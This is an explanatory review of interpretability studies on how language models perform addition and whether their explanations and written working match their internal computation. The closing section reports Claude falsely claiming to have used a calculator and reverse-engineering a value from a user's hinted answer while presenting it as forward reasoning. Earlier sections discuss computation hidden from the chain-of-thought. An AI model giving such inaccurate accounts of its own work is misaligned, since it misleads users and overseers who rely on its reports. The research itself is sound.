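Lindsey and colleagues also drew a graph for the conversation itself, tracing back from Claude's one-word answer, 95, and found the same set of features as in the bare sum. This check matters because a model might add one way after "calc:" and another way when answering a user. Since the features match, we can compare Claude's explanation with the graph.

| Claude's words | Counterpart in the graph |
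|---|---|
| "added the ones (6+9=15)" | A lookup feature for 6 plus 9, leading to "the sum ends in 5" |
| "carried the 1" | None reported |
| "added the tens (3+5+1=9)" | None reported for 3+5 or for the extra 1; features for the rough size of both numbers lead to "near 92" |
| "resulting in 95" | A feature for sums ending in 95, and the answer |

The first clause is partly right. Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, by something close to recalling a fact from the addition table. But the result in the graph is only a final digit of 5, whereas Claude gave 15 in its explanation. The difference matters because Claude then claimed to carry the 1 from 15, and a final 5 alone leaves nothing to carry.

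Neither paper reports a carry feature, although one is possible in principle and would be easy to recognize. It would respond whenever the two ones digits total ten or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs. On an operand plot, it would appear as a triangle repeated in every ten-by-ten block, covering 4,500 of the 10,000 sums. The argument that the network must use lookup features doesn't rule out a carry feature, because a feature that took the sizes of the two ones digits as inputs and had a threshold of 9.5 would detect a carry in a single step.

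The trace shows no calculation that matches the tens clause. Claude's low-precision features respond to the rough size of each number as a whole, and 59 counts as near 60 partly because of its 9. Column addition would use only the 5 in the tens place until the carry arrived. The feature for numbers beginning with 9 matches the result of the clause, but it doesn't show that Claude added 3, 5 and 1 to get it. *MIB* reports a similar confusion in a Llama model, where a search for a carry variable seemed to find one in the middle layers. In the sums used for the test, however, the carry always went with the same change in the tens digit of the answer, and *MIB* concludes that the search had probably found the tens digit.

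The explanation also gets the order wrong. In column addition, the ones must be added before the tens, and Claude's reply describes that order with the word "then". In the graph, the pathways run in parallel and meet near the end.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. By that standard, the explanation is partly faithful about the ones digits, only slightly faithful about the tens and apparently not faithful at all about the carry. The match on the ones digits isn't evidence that Claude could detect what it had done, because the schoolbook method also starts by adding the ones digits.

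### Two ways of learning

Lindsey and colleagues say the model can add but lacks "metacognitive" insight into how it does so. In their account, its explanation doesn't match its method because it learned to explain sums by imitating text but learned to do them by training on the answers.

Backpropagation shapes both the model's ability to add and its ability to explain addition. It works out how each connection in the network contributed to an error in predicting the text, so that training can adjust the connection. But the training text doesn't always show how a sum was done. A worked example in a textbook prints its steps, so a model that learns to predict the example learns to write those steps. A list of references prints "36" and "1995" with no working, so the model can develop any method that gives the right year. This process doesn't compare the steps a model writes with the steps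 it performs, so a mismatch would go uncorrected as long as the explanation read like the ones people write and the sum came out right.

This is a plausible explanation of how such a mismatch could arise, but neither paper showed that this one arose that way, because neither varied a model's training to see whether its explanations changed.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation that produced 95, but they report no graph for the words of the explanation. Anthropic's plain-language article describes Claude as seemingly "unaware" of its strategies, but a mismatch between the explanation and the computation isn't enough to establish that. Claude might have had some access to the earlier computation and still given the standard method, for example because it took the question as a request for a way to check the answer. Researchers could test this by altering the sum features at the point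 where Claude produced the 95, keeping the visible text the same, and seeing whether the explanation changed.

### What the graph could have missed

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. This selection casts more doubt on how far the finding generalizes than on the graph for 36+59, which the interventions mostly supported.

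The graph shows no carry, but it is incomplete by design, so the model may still have used one. A carry could be in the error terms or among the features that the program removed. It could also affect the answer by changing the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and doesn't explain, or be spread over many features whose labels don't reveal it. A hidden carry is plausible because probes have found carry-like information in other models, including Qwen3-4B in *The Shape of Addition* (2026).

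A transcoder may also reach the right outputs by a different mechanism from the model it replaces, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, as Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, shows one way this can happen. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder rewrote circuits with several steps in a row as sums of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. Column addition also has several steps in a row, from the ones to the carry to the tens. If a transcoder rewrote it in the same way, the result might look roughly like parallel pathways that add their effects together. A toy model with true-or-false inputs is very different from Claude, and the interventions on the original model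 offer some protection against this error, though they would offer more if one of them had distinguished column addition from parallel pathways.

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from five organizations, adds that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in a network. Where other researchers had found numbers arranged in a helix, attribution graphs showed separate lookup features. The review also calls attribution graphs "execution traces", meaning that each shows how a model handled one prompt and doesn't directly give its general algorithm. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues went partly beyond single traces by examining the weights between features across all 10,000 sums. They found, for instance, that features for answers ending in 5 receive input from both 7+8 and 6+9.

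### Repeats on other sums and models

The finding about how Claude adds has some support beyond one sum and one model. Besides the weights across all 10,000 sums, Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of features in their 18-layer research model, though these were less precise and the model got 98.6% of the sums right. That model wasn't trained as a chat assistant, and the researchers don't report asking it to explain how it adds.

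In May 2025, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software from Anthropic that lets other groups draw attribution graphs of open-weight models. By the time of the review, the software supported Gemma-2-2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B, and people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. The review reports that this work reproduced many of the original findings.

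Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism that researchers had already described by other means. It used GPT-2 Small, which can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The transcoder's features for large numbers were sensible but didn't entirely match the earlier description. The most influential feature promoted late years with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

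None of this work repeats the comparison between a model's explanation of a sum and a graph of how it did the sum. No one appears to have published a repeat on other sums, an open-weight model or any model released in 2026. The evidence that Claude misdescribed its addition still comes from one short exchange with a model from October 2024.

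## Other studies of how language models add

We can only call Claude's explanation unfaithful if we know how Claude did the sum, and what we know comes from one method that one company used on its own model. Researchers elsewhere have studied addition in open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. In the main studies of general-purpose models, they didn't find the schoolbook method either, which makes the trace of Claude more believable. But they describe what they did find in quite different terms and disagree about whether it counts as an algorithm.

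### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99 partly as positions on a line, with larger numbers further along, and partly as positions on a set of circles. A circle with a period of 10 works like a dial with ten marks. The numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a mark, so a number's position on the dial gives only its last digit. A circle with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. On a circle with a period of 100, the numbers from 0 to 99 go round once.

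They call the combination a generalized helix, because a point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces the shape of a spring. If h(a) is the internal activity for the number a, their description is:

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a table of numbers that they fitted to the model. A flexible enough formula will fit almost anything, so they also tested whether the models use the helix. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activity for that number with the activity the helix formula gives for the correct number, a, and measured how much the score for the answer to a+b rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied over the model's actual activity for a and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers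 in shuffled order had little or no effect.

Addition is easy on a dial: turn it by the first number, then by the second. Earlier researchers had found small networks doing this and named the method the Clock algorithm. In terms of the cosines and sines above, it relies on a standard identity:

cos(2π(a+b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T)

Kantamneni and Tegmark followed the process most closely in GPT-J. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the two helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. For the other two models, the main evidence for the Clock algorithm is that the sum's helix appears at the last position, but other steps might also produce it. The helix is also an incomplete description of how models represent numbers. On integer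 division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, a generic summary of the model's activity did better than the helix.

### One module for sums, days and months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B gets from two numbers to their sum, the step that matters most for Claude's explanation. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Language models represent the months on a circle of twelve, but the model doesn't find the answer by moving six places round it.

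Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, works through 6+8 one circle at a time. The only thing each circle needs is a remainder after division:

| Circle | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 8 | 14, which becomes 4 |

The model does these small additions in parallel. A remainder of 4 on the period-10 circle leaves 4, 14, 24 and so on as candidates, and larger circles select 14. The period-100 circle could in principle identify any number below 100 alone, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. Goodfire's researchers think the model also uses small circles because large ones are imprecise. A result from Feucht and colleagues supports this explanation. They found two neurons that handle odd and even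 sums, and when they switched these off, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

The same method would add 36 and 59 without a carry. The sum's remainder is 1 on the period-2 circle, 0 on the period-5 circle and 5 on the period-10 circle, while the larger circles put the sum around 95. On the period-10 circle, adding 6 and 9 goes past the top and ends at 5. Column addition would carry a 1 to the next column for that full turn, but the final position on the circle doesn't show it.

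To show that sums and months share this machinery, Feucht and colleagues copied the model's activity from one kind of question into the other. When they copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into any question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14. Swaps from months into sums gave either the expected number or exactly 100 more than it in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. Even when the model had named the wrong month, the swap often showed that it had computed the right sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

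Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, do much of the computation. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two values computed from its input, which suits the products in the identity above. In the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value from each of the two inputs. In plain sums, both values depend on both numbers, so it is less clear how the neurons combine them.

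This account has gaps too. The researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers by adjusting them, and Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". The 28 neurons probably don't include all those with long periods, since most of the errors they make on their own involve large numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* warns against assuming that other models have the same module. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same model sharpened the circles already present at layer 18, so further training seems to build on them.

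### Heuristics and digit circuits

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two Llama 3 models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that all four do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce most of the models' correct answers, and each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. For 226−68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Many such small increases together give 158 the highest score.

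The researchers drew up a list of such rules by looking at neurons, then wrote a program to match neurons to the rules. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule should apply, and it fell less on other problems. The rules also help to explain errors. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support than usual, although there was no shortage of them.

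Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that people chose the rules. They count a neuron as following a rule if the two overlap by more than 60%, so a neuron that closely matches "the result is between 150 and 180" might still be better described by a rule that nobody put on the list.

*Modular Arithmetic* describes a tidier arrangement, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In one example, Llama 3 8B is adding 347 + 231 = 578. The researchers replace the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changes to 573, with the new last digit and the old first two. Over 200 pairs of sums, the intended change happened 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

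On average, about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B belonged to one of these groups, which is hard to reconcile with a module of 28 neurons unless most members contribute very little. The main experiments also used only sums without carries, where each digit of the answer depends on a single column. A network that computes the tens digit from the whole of both numbers could therefore look like one that computes it from the tens digits alone.

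### Where the accounts agree

Some of the disagreement is about the level of detail, and the different descriptions can all be true of the same neuron. For example, a neuron might be active whenever a sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, as 6+8 does. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic. Feucht and colleagues would put it in the cluster that computes the period-5 circle, and *Modular Arithmetic* would probably place it in the units group, because the remainder depends only on the last digit.

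*Modular Arithmetic* suggests that heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits. It examines the 20 highest-ranked neurons per group in each layer and reports, for instance, a neuron for even results in the units group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. The paper presents this analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't settle whether every heuristic is such a fragment. Nikankin and colleagues argue that circles are only part of the explanation, and range rules may be an example of what they leave out. If a neuron is active for results from 150 to 180 but not from 250 to 280, a period-100 circle doesn't explain it, because a neuron on that circle should be active in both ranges.

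The disagreement is also partly over the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues use it for a robust procedure that works on any numbers, as column addition does. By that standard, a collection of partial rules that sometimes produces the wrong answer is not an algorithm. It is still one in Marr's looser sense, because the network computes several partial facts about the sum and picks the answer that fits them best. The studies largely agree that the network does this. They also agree that most of the computation happens in middle and late MLPs at the last position, after attention has brought the two numbers there. Claude's low-precision and last-digit pathways fit the same description.

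One doubt about the trace of Claude is that a transcoder might make column addition look like parallel pathways. These studies found parallel partial results in the original models' neurons and activity, without using a transcoder. Their agreement with the trace makes such an artefact less likely, though it isn't a direct check because the models are different from Claude.

The same explanation would therefore also be poor for several models. If Llama 3.1 8B explained 36+59 by carrying the 1, it too would be describing column-by-column steps that nobody has found in it. An explanation that mentioned a rough total and an exact last digit would be much closer, but it might still be incomplete if, as Queloz and Beckmann warn, the model has more than one method for the task.

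### Looking for a carry

*Addition in Four Movements* cites earlier work in which a tiny two-layer network learned to add columns and pass on carries. It is harder to tell whether general-purpose models do this when they answer directly.

In the carry test from *Modular Arithmetic*, Llama 3 8B added 347 and 231 while its units activity was replaced with that from 347+415. The probability of 572 rose much more than the probability of 582, the answer with a carry. The paper concludes that the network probably handles carries somewhere outside the digit groups. The result would look the same if the model did not carry at all and instead took the tens digit from an estimate of the total, which the swap left unchanged.

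The probes in *Addition in Four Movements* gave a more encouraging result, since they could read the carries almost perfectly. But the whole sum became readable over much the same layers. If the network were adding column by column, we would expect the carry to become readable clearly earlier than the answer that depends on it. The carry could also show up simply because a network that has the sum, by any method, has the information that determines the carry. For example, anyone who knows that 36 plus another number makes 95 can tell that the ones column carried, because the 5 at the end of 95 is smaller than the 6 at the end of 36.

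*The Shape of Addition* found something between a carry and an estimate. Qwen3-4B had to add three ten-digit numbers, writing the answer from left to right. At each digit it therefore needed to know what would come over from columns it hadn't yet written. The paper calls this quantity the carry potential. For a given column, with r₁ the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the one after that, and so on, it is:

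Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + …

The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123+392+136, the tens digits total 14 and the units total 11, so the potential Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The model's activity varied smoothly with Φ rather than just jumping between whole numbers. Off-by-one errors were concentrated where Φ was close to a whole number, as if the network sometimes rounded a slightly noisy estimate of Φ the wrong way.

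Other work on long sums found errors in similar places. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) counts what it calls close carries, which occur in about 20% of columns. It assumes that a model has the same chance p of going wrong at each close carry and makes no other mistakes, so its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is (1−p)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum would have about 15 close carries, and a model with a 1% error rate at each would get the whole answer right about 86% of the time. This formula often matched the models' errors, though not for every model. Someone who looks up 6+9=15 and carries the 1 has no particular reason to find one carry closer than another, so the pattern suggests estimation.

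If a model like Qwen3-4B explained a long sum by saying that it had carried a 1, the explanation would be at least partly faithful. The network seems to compute the carry from the columns to the right, although as a quantity like 1.51 rather than a digit. This doesn't make Claude's explanation faithful, because Claude produced 95 as a single token instead of writing it column by column.

How a model splits numbers into tokens affects how it adds them. *Modular Arithmetic* studied Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per token. When the model was about to write the hundreds digit of a sum, it had a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller group for the tens and none for the units. The tens group may check for a carry. Checking the tens is usually enough, but not for 248+353, where the tens digits add up to 9 and a carry from the units brings them to 10.

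*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) reports that very small models trained on addition treated the hundreds position as a marker for whether a carry had arrived, rather than as an ordinary digit. They got fewer than 1% of genuine three-digit problems right.

### Trying to change the carry

If a model uses a carry, changing it should change the tens digit by one. *MIB* tests this. While a model adds 17 and 25, the researchers replace the part of its activity that supposedly holds the carry with the same part from 30+47, which has no carry. The answer should drop from 42 to 32. With the best search method, at its best layer, it did so in 65% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B. The same method reached 91% when the target was the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. For Gemma-2 2B, the carry results were no better than chance. *MIB* suggests that these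 models may have no carry variable, or may hold the carry in a form that the methods can't isolate. Dalton had a similar failure with Olmo 3. Pushing its activity along the direction from which a probe reads the carry affected the answer no more than control pushes did.

A year later, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that an intervention can meet the usual standard for finding the carry without having found it. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and a search method only slightly more flexible than the one in *MIB*. They copied what appeared to be the model's representation of "no carry" from 18+11 into 27+64, which changed the answer from 91 to 81.

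Their explanation starts from two directions in the network's activity. One separates sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving along the other adds ten to the model's answer or subtracts ten from it. The two may be unrelated in normal operation, but a flexible enough search can link them, so that swapping the first also shifts the second. The result, which they call a parasite feature, looks like a carry that controls the tens digit, although the researchers' search created the connection.

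Several checks supported this reading. When Sutter and colleagues mapped how the answer changed across the plane they had found, the two directions were at right angles, whereas they lined up for a feature that a model really uses, whether a verb's subject is singular or plural. Removing the plane from the network lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no real carry would do. The small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive alone, because networks can compensate for a missing part, but together the checks are convincing.

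This makes the evidence about carries harder to interpret. An intervention might fail only because the method missed the carry, and even a successful one doesn't show that the model has a carry. Whether Llama 3.1 8B carries is still unknown, but after this much searching, it seems unlikely that the model stores a simple yes-or-no carry in one place.

### A network that held the textbook steps but didn't pass them on

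Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, ran the clearest test of whether a readable intermediate step is a step the network uses. Their task was to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero on the right, the answer is:

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, B^D is 16 and 255/16 is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15, which is the answer. Like column addition, the formula has definite intermediate quantities. A network that followed it would first compute B^D, then N/B^D, then the rounded quotient.

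They trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch, with numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base they had not seen. Probes found all the textbook quantities inside the networks. A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average. At the position of the digit D, B^D scored 1.00 and both versions of the quotient scored 0.96. Predicting them directly from N, B and D with an equally simple formula scored only 0.25 and 0.50. Many researchers would have taken this as good evidence that the networks follow the formula.

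As a control, Darade and Thorat ran the same probes on untrained networks with the same design. The intermediate quantities were still substantially readable, in some cases nearly as well as in the trained networks. An untrained network can't do the task, so much of what the probes found came from the way the network mixes its inputs rather than from a method it had learned.

Attention lets the positions where the network writes its answer read from the position of D. The next experiment blocked this route to test what the answer depended on. Blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. Counting the first layer as 0, blocking it from layer 1 onwards reduced accuracy to 35%, but blocking it from layer 2 left accuracy at 91%, and blocking it from layer 4 had almost no effect. The quotient was easiest to read at layer 2, but the answer depended mostly on information that attention had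 carried from D before that layer.

Darade and Thorat then left the route open but changed what it carried. While a network worked on one problem, they replaced what the answer positions read from D's position with the corresponding activity from another problem. Suppose the first problem is the one above, whose answer is 15, and the second has the same base and digit position but N = 100, which makes its quotient 6.25 and its answer 6. If the route carried the quotient, the network should now answer 6.

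When the other problem differed only in N or only in B, the network always kept its original answer. When it differed only in D, the network switched to the other problem's answer in 99.84% of cases. So the route carried information to the answer positions about which digit to report, but nothing usable about the number or the base. Yet a probe could read quantities that depend on all three at the position where the route starts.

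A wider search for the routes that matter consistently found that N, B and D reach the answer positions mostly separately and combine there. A network that kept only the connections between positions chosen by this search, about 28% of those possible, still got 93.4% of problems right. The three networks shared nearly all of these connections.

Darade and Thorat conclude only that the quantities they could read at D's position were not the ones the network passed on to produce its answer. They did not work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, so the networks might still carry out something like the formula there. The result shows that probes can read quantities a network doesn't use for its answer, even when the task is simple, the steps are known exactly and the probes are close to perfect. It doesn't show how often this happens in a model like Claude, because the networks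 are small and trained on a single task.

The same could be true of a carry. Suppose someone trained a probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku that detected, for every sum, whether the ones digits added up to ten or more. That would fill a gap in the published graph, but "carried the 1" would still be unsupported as a report of how Claude got 95, because the probe wouldn't show that the tens digit depends on that signal. To test this, researchers would have to replace the signal with one from a sum that has no carry, leave the rest of the computation unchanged, and see whether the answer changed from 95 to 85. Given the findings in *Parasite Features*, they would also have to show that Claude gets sums with carries wrong when the signal is missing.

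## When the working is written before the answer

Researchers have had little success finding a carry inside a general-purpose language model. But if Claude writes "6+9=15, carry 1" before it answers, the carry is in the text, where every later forward pass can use it. When Claude reaches "3+5", it can add the written 1 and output 9, as column addition requires. The written explanation could then be part of how Claude reached its answer.

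The written steps could also have no effect on the answer. The numbers 36 and 59 are still in the prompt, so the model can get 95 from a rough total and a last digit, as it did before. To test this, one could change the line to "6+9=15, carry 0" and let the model continue. If it relies on the written carry, it should answer 85. An answer of 95 could mean that it ignored the carry, or that it read the line and corrected the mistake.

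Working that the model relies on can be faithful about which numbers went from one step to the next without explaining how the network did any single step. The 15 in "6+9=15" comes from its own forward pass, and the text doesn't describe how that pass produced it. Dalton gives an example from Olmo 3, using a tool that estimates which words a layer's activity would lead to. In a line of working that read "6+8+1=15", the tool ranked 14 above 15 at a late layer, just before the result. The network may have added the digits by then but not yet the carry, though Dalton treats such readings only as candidates for what the activity contains.

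### Early tests on shortened and altered working

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, interfered with a model's working in several ways. They cut it off after each sentence and asked for the answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the part they removed or spoiled. The results varied widely between tasks. On school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra word problems.

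They also gave models of different sizes sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits, and counted how often a model gave the same answer with and without working. The answers agreed more often for larger models and easier sums, so the working seemed to matter least in cases like 36+59. The working didn't always follow the schoolbook method. For 264+964, their 175-billion-parameter model split 964 into 900 and 64, added the 900 to get 1164 and then the 64 to get 1228, with no mention of a carry.

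For simple sums, this measure can miss a model's reliance on its working. If the model can get the right answer both with and without working, its answer won't change when the working is removed, even if it uses every line it writes. Lanham and colleagues also point out that they had no independent view of the model's internal process to check the working against.

In another test, they replaced the working with rows of dots. Accuracy didn't improve, which suggested that the model wasn't using the extra passes for calculations it left out of the text. But Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that meaningless filler does make many recent models more accurate on arithmetic and other tasks, so some of their computation probably never appears in what they write.

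### Olmo 3 with and without working

Dalton ran a much fuller set of tests on one small model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Its developers have released versions from successive stages of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The imitation version learned to copy example replies. The preference version also learned from judgements about which of two replies is better. The final version also went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for answers that a program could check.

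Dalton gave each version 384 sums, 128 each with two-digit, four-digit and six-digit numbers. Each version did every sum twice, once when told to give only the answer and once when told to solve the problem step by step. The comparison below leaves out any sum that a version failed to finish within 2,048 tokens under either instruction.

| Version | Sums compared | Correct, answer only | Correct, with working | Change in points |
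|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 |
| Preference | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 |
| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 |

Only the final version's gain was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the last stage of training made working more helpful. On the 290 sums that both the imitation and final versions finished, working added 2.4 points for the imitation version and 6.2 for the final version, a difference that could easily be chance. The final version also often kept writing without stopping. It finished only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums under both instructions, so its 93.1% leaves out many of the sums where working ought to matter most.

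On two-digit sums, all three versions were right at least 97.7% of the time across both instructions combined. Dalton also searched the public post-training data and found 76 of the 98 different two-digit sums in it, but only one of the four-digit sums and none of the six-digit ones. Olmo 3 therefore has little need to write out working for a sum like 36+59, and may have memorized the answer.

### Working borrowed from another version

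The working and the answer can agree just because the same network produced both. To test how well a model writes working separately from how well it uses it, Dalton took working written by one version of Olmo 3 and inserted it into another version's reply, as if that version had written it. On 77 four- and six-digit sums, all three versions gave better answers with the final version's working than with working from the other two. Given the same working, the three did about equally well. Later training seems to have improved the working Olmo 3 writes more than its ability to use it.

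In a separate run, Dalton swapped working between the imitation and final versions on 100 two- and four-digit sums. With no working, the two versions got 99% and 98% right. When Dalton cut the working off two-thirds of the way through and asked for the answer, accuracy was between 17% and 22%. With the complete working, it was between 89% and 96%, depending on which version had written the working and which was reading it. So on sums these versions could already do, complete working lowered accuracy slightly and unfinished working lowered it much more.

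Longer sums gave a similar curve. On four- and six-digit sums, a version could often give the right answer before any working, but not after the first few lines, and then could again near the end. Halfway through the working, no pairing of writer and reader had settled permanently on the right answer in more than 18.8% of runs. Dalton warns against concluding that the model forgets an answer it once had. Half-finished working contains many subtotals and column results, and a model that has to answer at that point may give one of those instead.

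A model that ignored its working should give the same answer wherever someone cut the working off, so this effect suggests that the working influences the answer. But a number in the working can throw off the answer without the model calculating anything from it.

Wrong working gives stronger evidence that the working influences the answer. On ten sums, the imitation version's working led to a wrong answer, although both versions could do the sums correctly with no working. Given this faulty working, the imitation version gave the same wrong answer on all ten. The final version gave it on seven and gave the right answer on the other three.

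Each version that followed the working may have redone the last step from the written digits and carries, or copied a total that the working had already reached. Dalton doesn't establish which. If a version copied the total, the lines about carries didn't directly affect its answer, though the original writer may have used them to reach that total.

### Hiding the written carry

To find out which lines a model depends on, Dalton blocked attention to individual lines. A blocked line stays in the text, but no later position can attend to it at any layer. With the working held fixed, Dalton measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the following lines and the answer. Blocking lines that applied a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", had a larger effect on the preference and final versions than on the imitation version. Blocking a heading or a restatement of the problem had little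 effect on any version.

Dalton then had each version continue from the same working, which the final version had written for a few dozen four-digit sums. Hiding only the line that applied a carry did little more damage than hiding a random line. The line before it usually gives the carry too, as in "write down 2, carry over 1", so the model could have read it there. Dalton next hid both lines and compared the result with hiding a random pair.

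| Version | Correct, nothing hidden | Correct, both carry lines hidden | Correct, random pair hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 92.9% | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Preference | 78.6% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Final | 92.9% | 53.6% | 78.6% |

Without the two carry lines, the final version got almost half of the sums wrong, even though it could still read both numbers in the prompt and everything else it had written. This is the best evidence in the study that a written carry can be part of the computation. Dalton also used a narrower measure, whether the digit in the affected column changed, and found a clear effect only for the final version.

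The missing carry may not be the whole explanation, because hiding the two lines also caused errors in other columns and made the model more likely to keep writing without finishing. A gap in the calculation could cause errors for reasons unrelated to the carry's value. Changing the written 1 to a 0 would be a cleaner test, because the calculation would still be complete and, if the model uses the written carry, its answer should be wrong by a known amount.

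Hiding a line mostly affected the lines soon after it. For the final version, the average effect on the next line was about 65 times the effect on lines at least eleven places further on. Direct effects on the answer came mostly from the last fifth of the working. Column addition would produce this pattern, since each carry matters only to the next column and the digits are combined into the answer at the end. But neighbouring sentences depend on each other in most texts, so the pattern isn't specific to carrying.

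### Why the internal carry was hard to change

Dalton's failed attempts to control the carry by changing the network's internal activity also involved written working. In the more elaborate of them, Olmo 3 was continuing a column-by-column calculation, and the text gave the carry twice, at the end of the previous column and again in its own sentence. Dalton swapped about half of the dimensions of the model's activity at one layer, just before the next column, but the swap still rarely had the predicted effect. In the imitation version, it also disturbed other digits in more than a third of cases.

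Simply copying activity across did no better. It moved the model towards the predicted digit in 42.2% of cases, which is less than half.

The written carry stayed the same during the swaps, which could explain some of the failures. If Olmo 3 takes the carry from the text, the model can reread it at positions the swap didn't touch and continue as before. Changing the written carry and the internal activity separately, and then together, would help test this.

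Dalton treats parts of Olmo 3's working as more likely to be faithful if they affect the answer, but doesn't claim that the working is faithful or address the wider problem of faithfulness. The paper also covers only one family of models. Their training data and training method both changed from stage to stage, so the differences between versions can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

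### A square root, a cosine and a hint

Tests like Dalton's examine how a line of working affects the answer. A line can pass such a test and still be misleading about where its contents came from. To check this, researchers have to trace the computation that produced the line, as Anthropic did for three pieces of working by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. Claude's written steps gave the root correctly, and the attribution graph contained features for the square root of 64, the expected intermediate step. Anthropic describes this working as faithful.

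Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't easily compute without a tool. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a value. The graph showed no sign of a calculation and suggested that Claude had guessed. Anthropic's researchers add that the graph is incomplete and that Claude might have favoured values common for cosines.

The guess still mattered, because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5 and a different guess could have led to a different answer. A test that cut the working short or altered the value would probably have changed the answer, correctly showing that the model relied on this step, even though the claim about the calculator was false.

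In the last case, the user asked for the same cosine but said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 that Claude was about to multiply by (4/5 = 0.8). Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer but wrote its working as if it had gone forwards. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so a reader who checked roughly might accept 0.8 as a rounded value.

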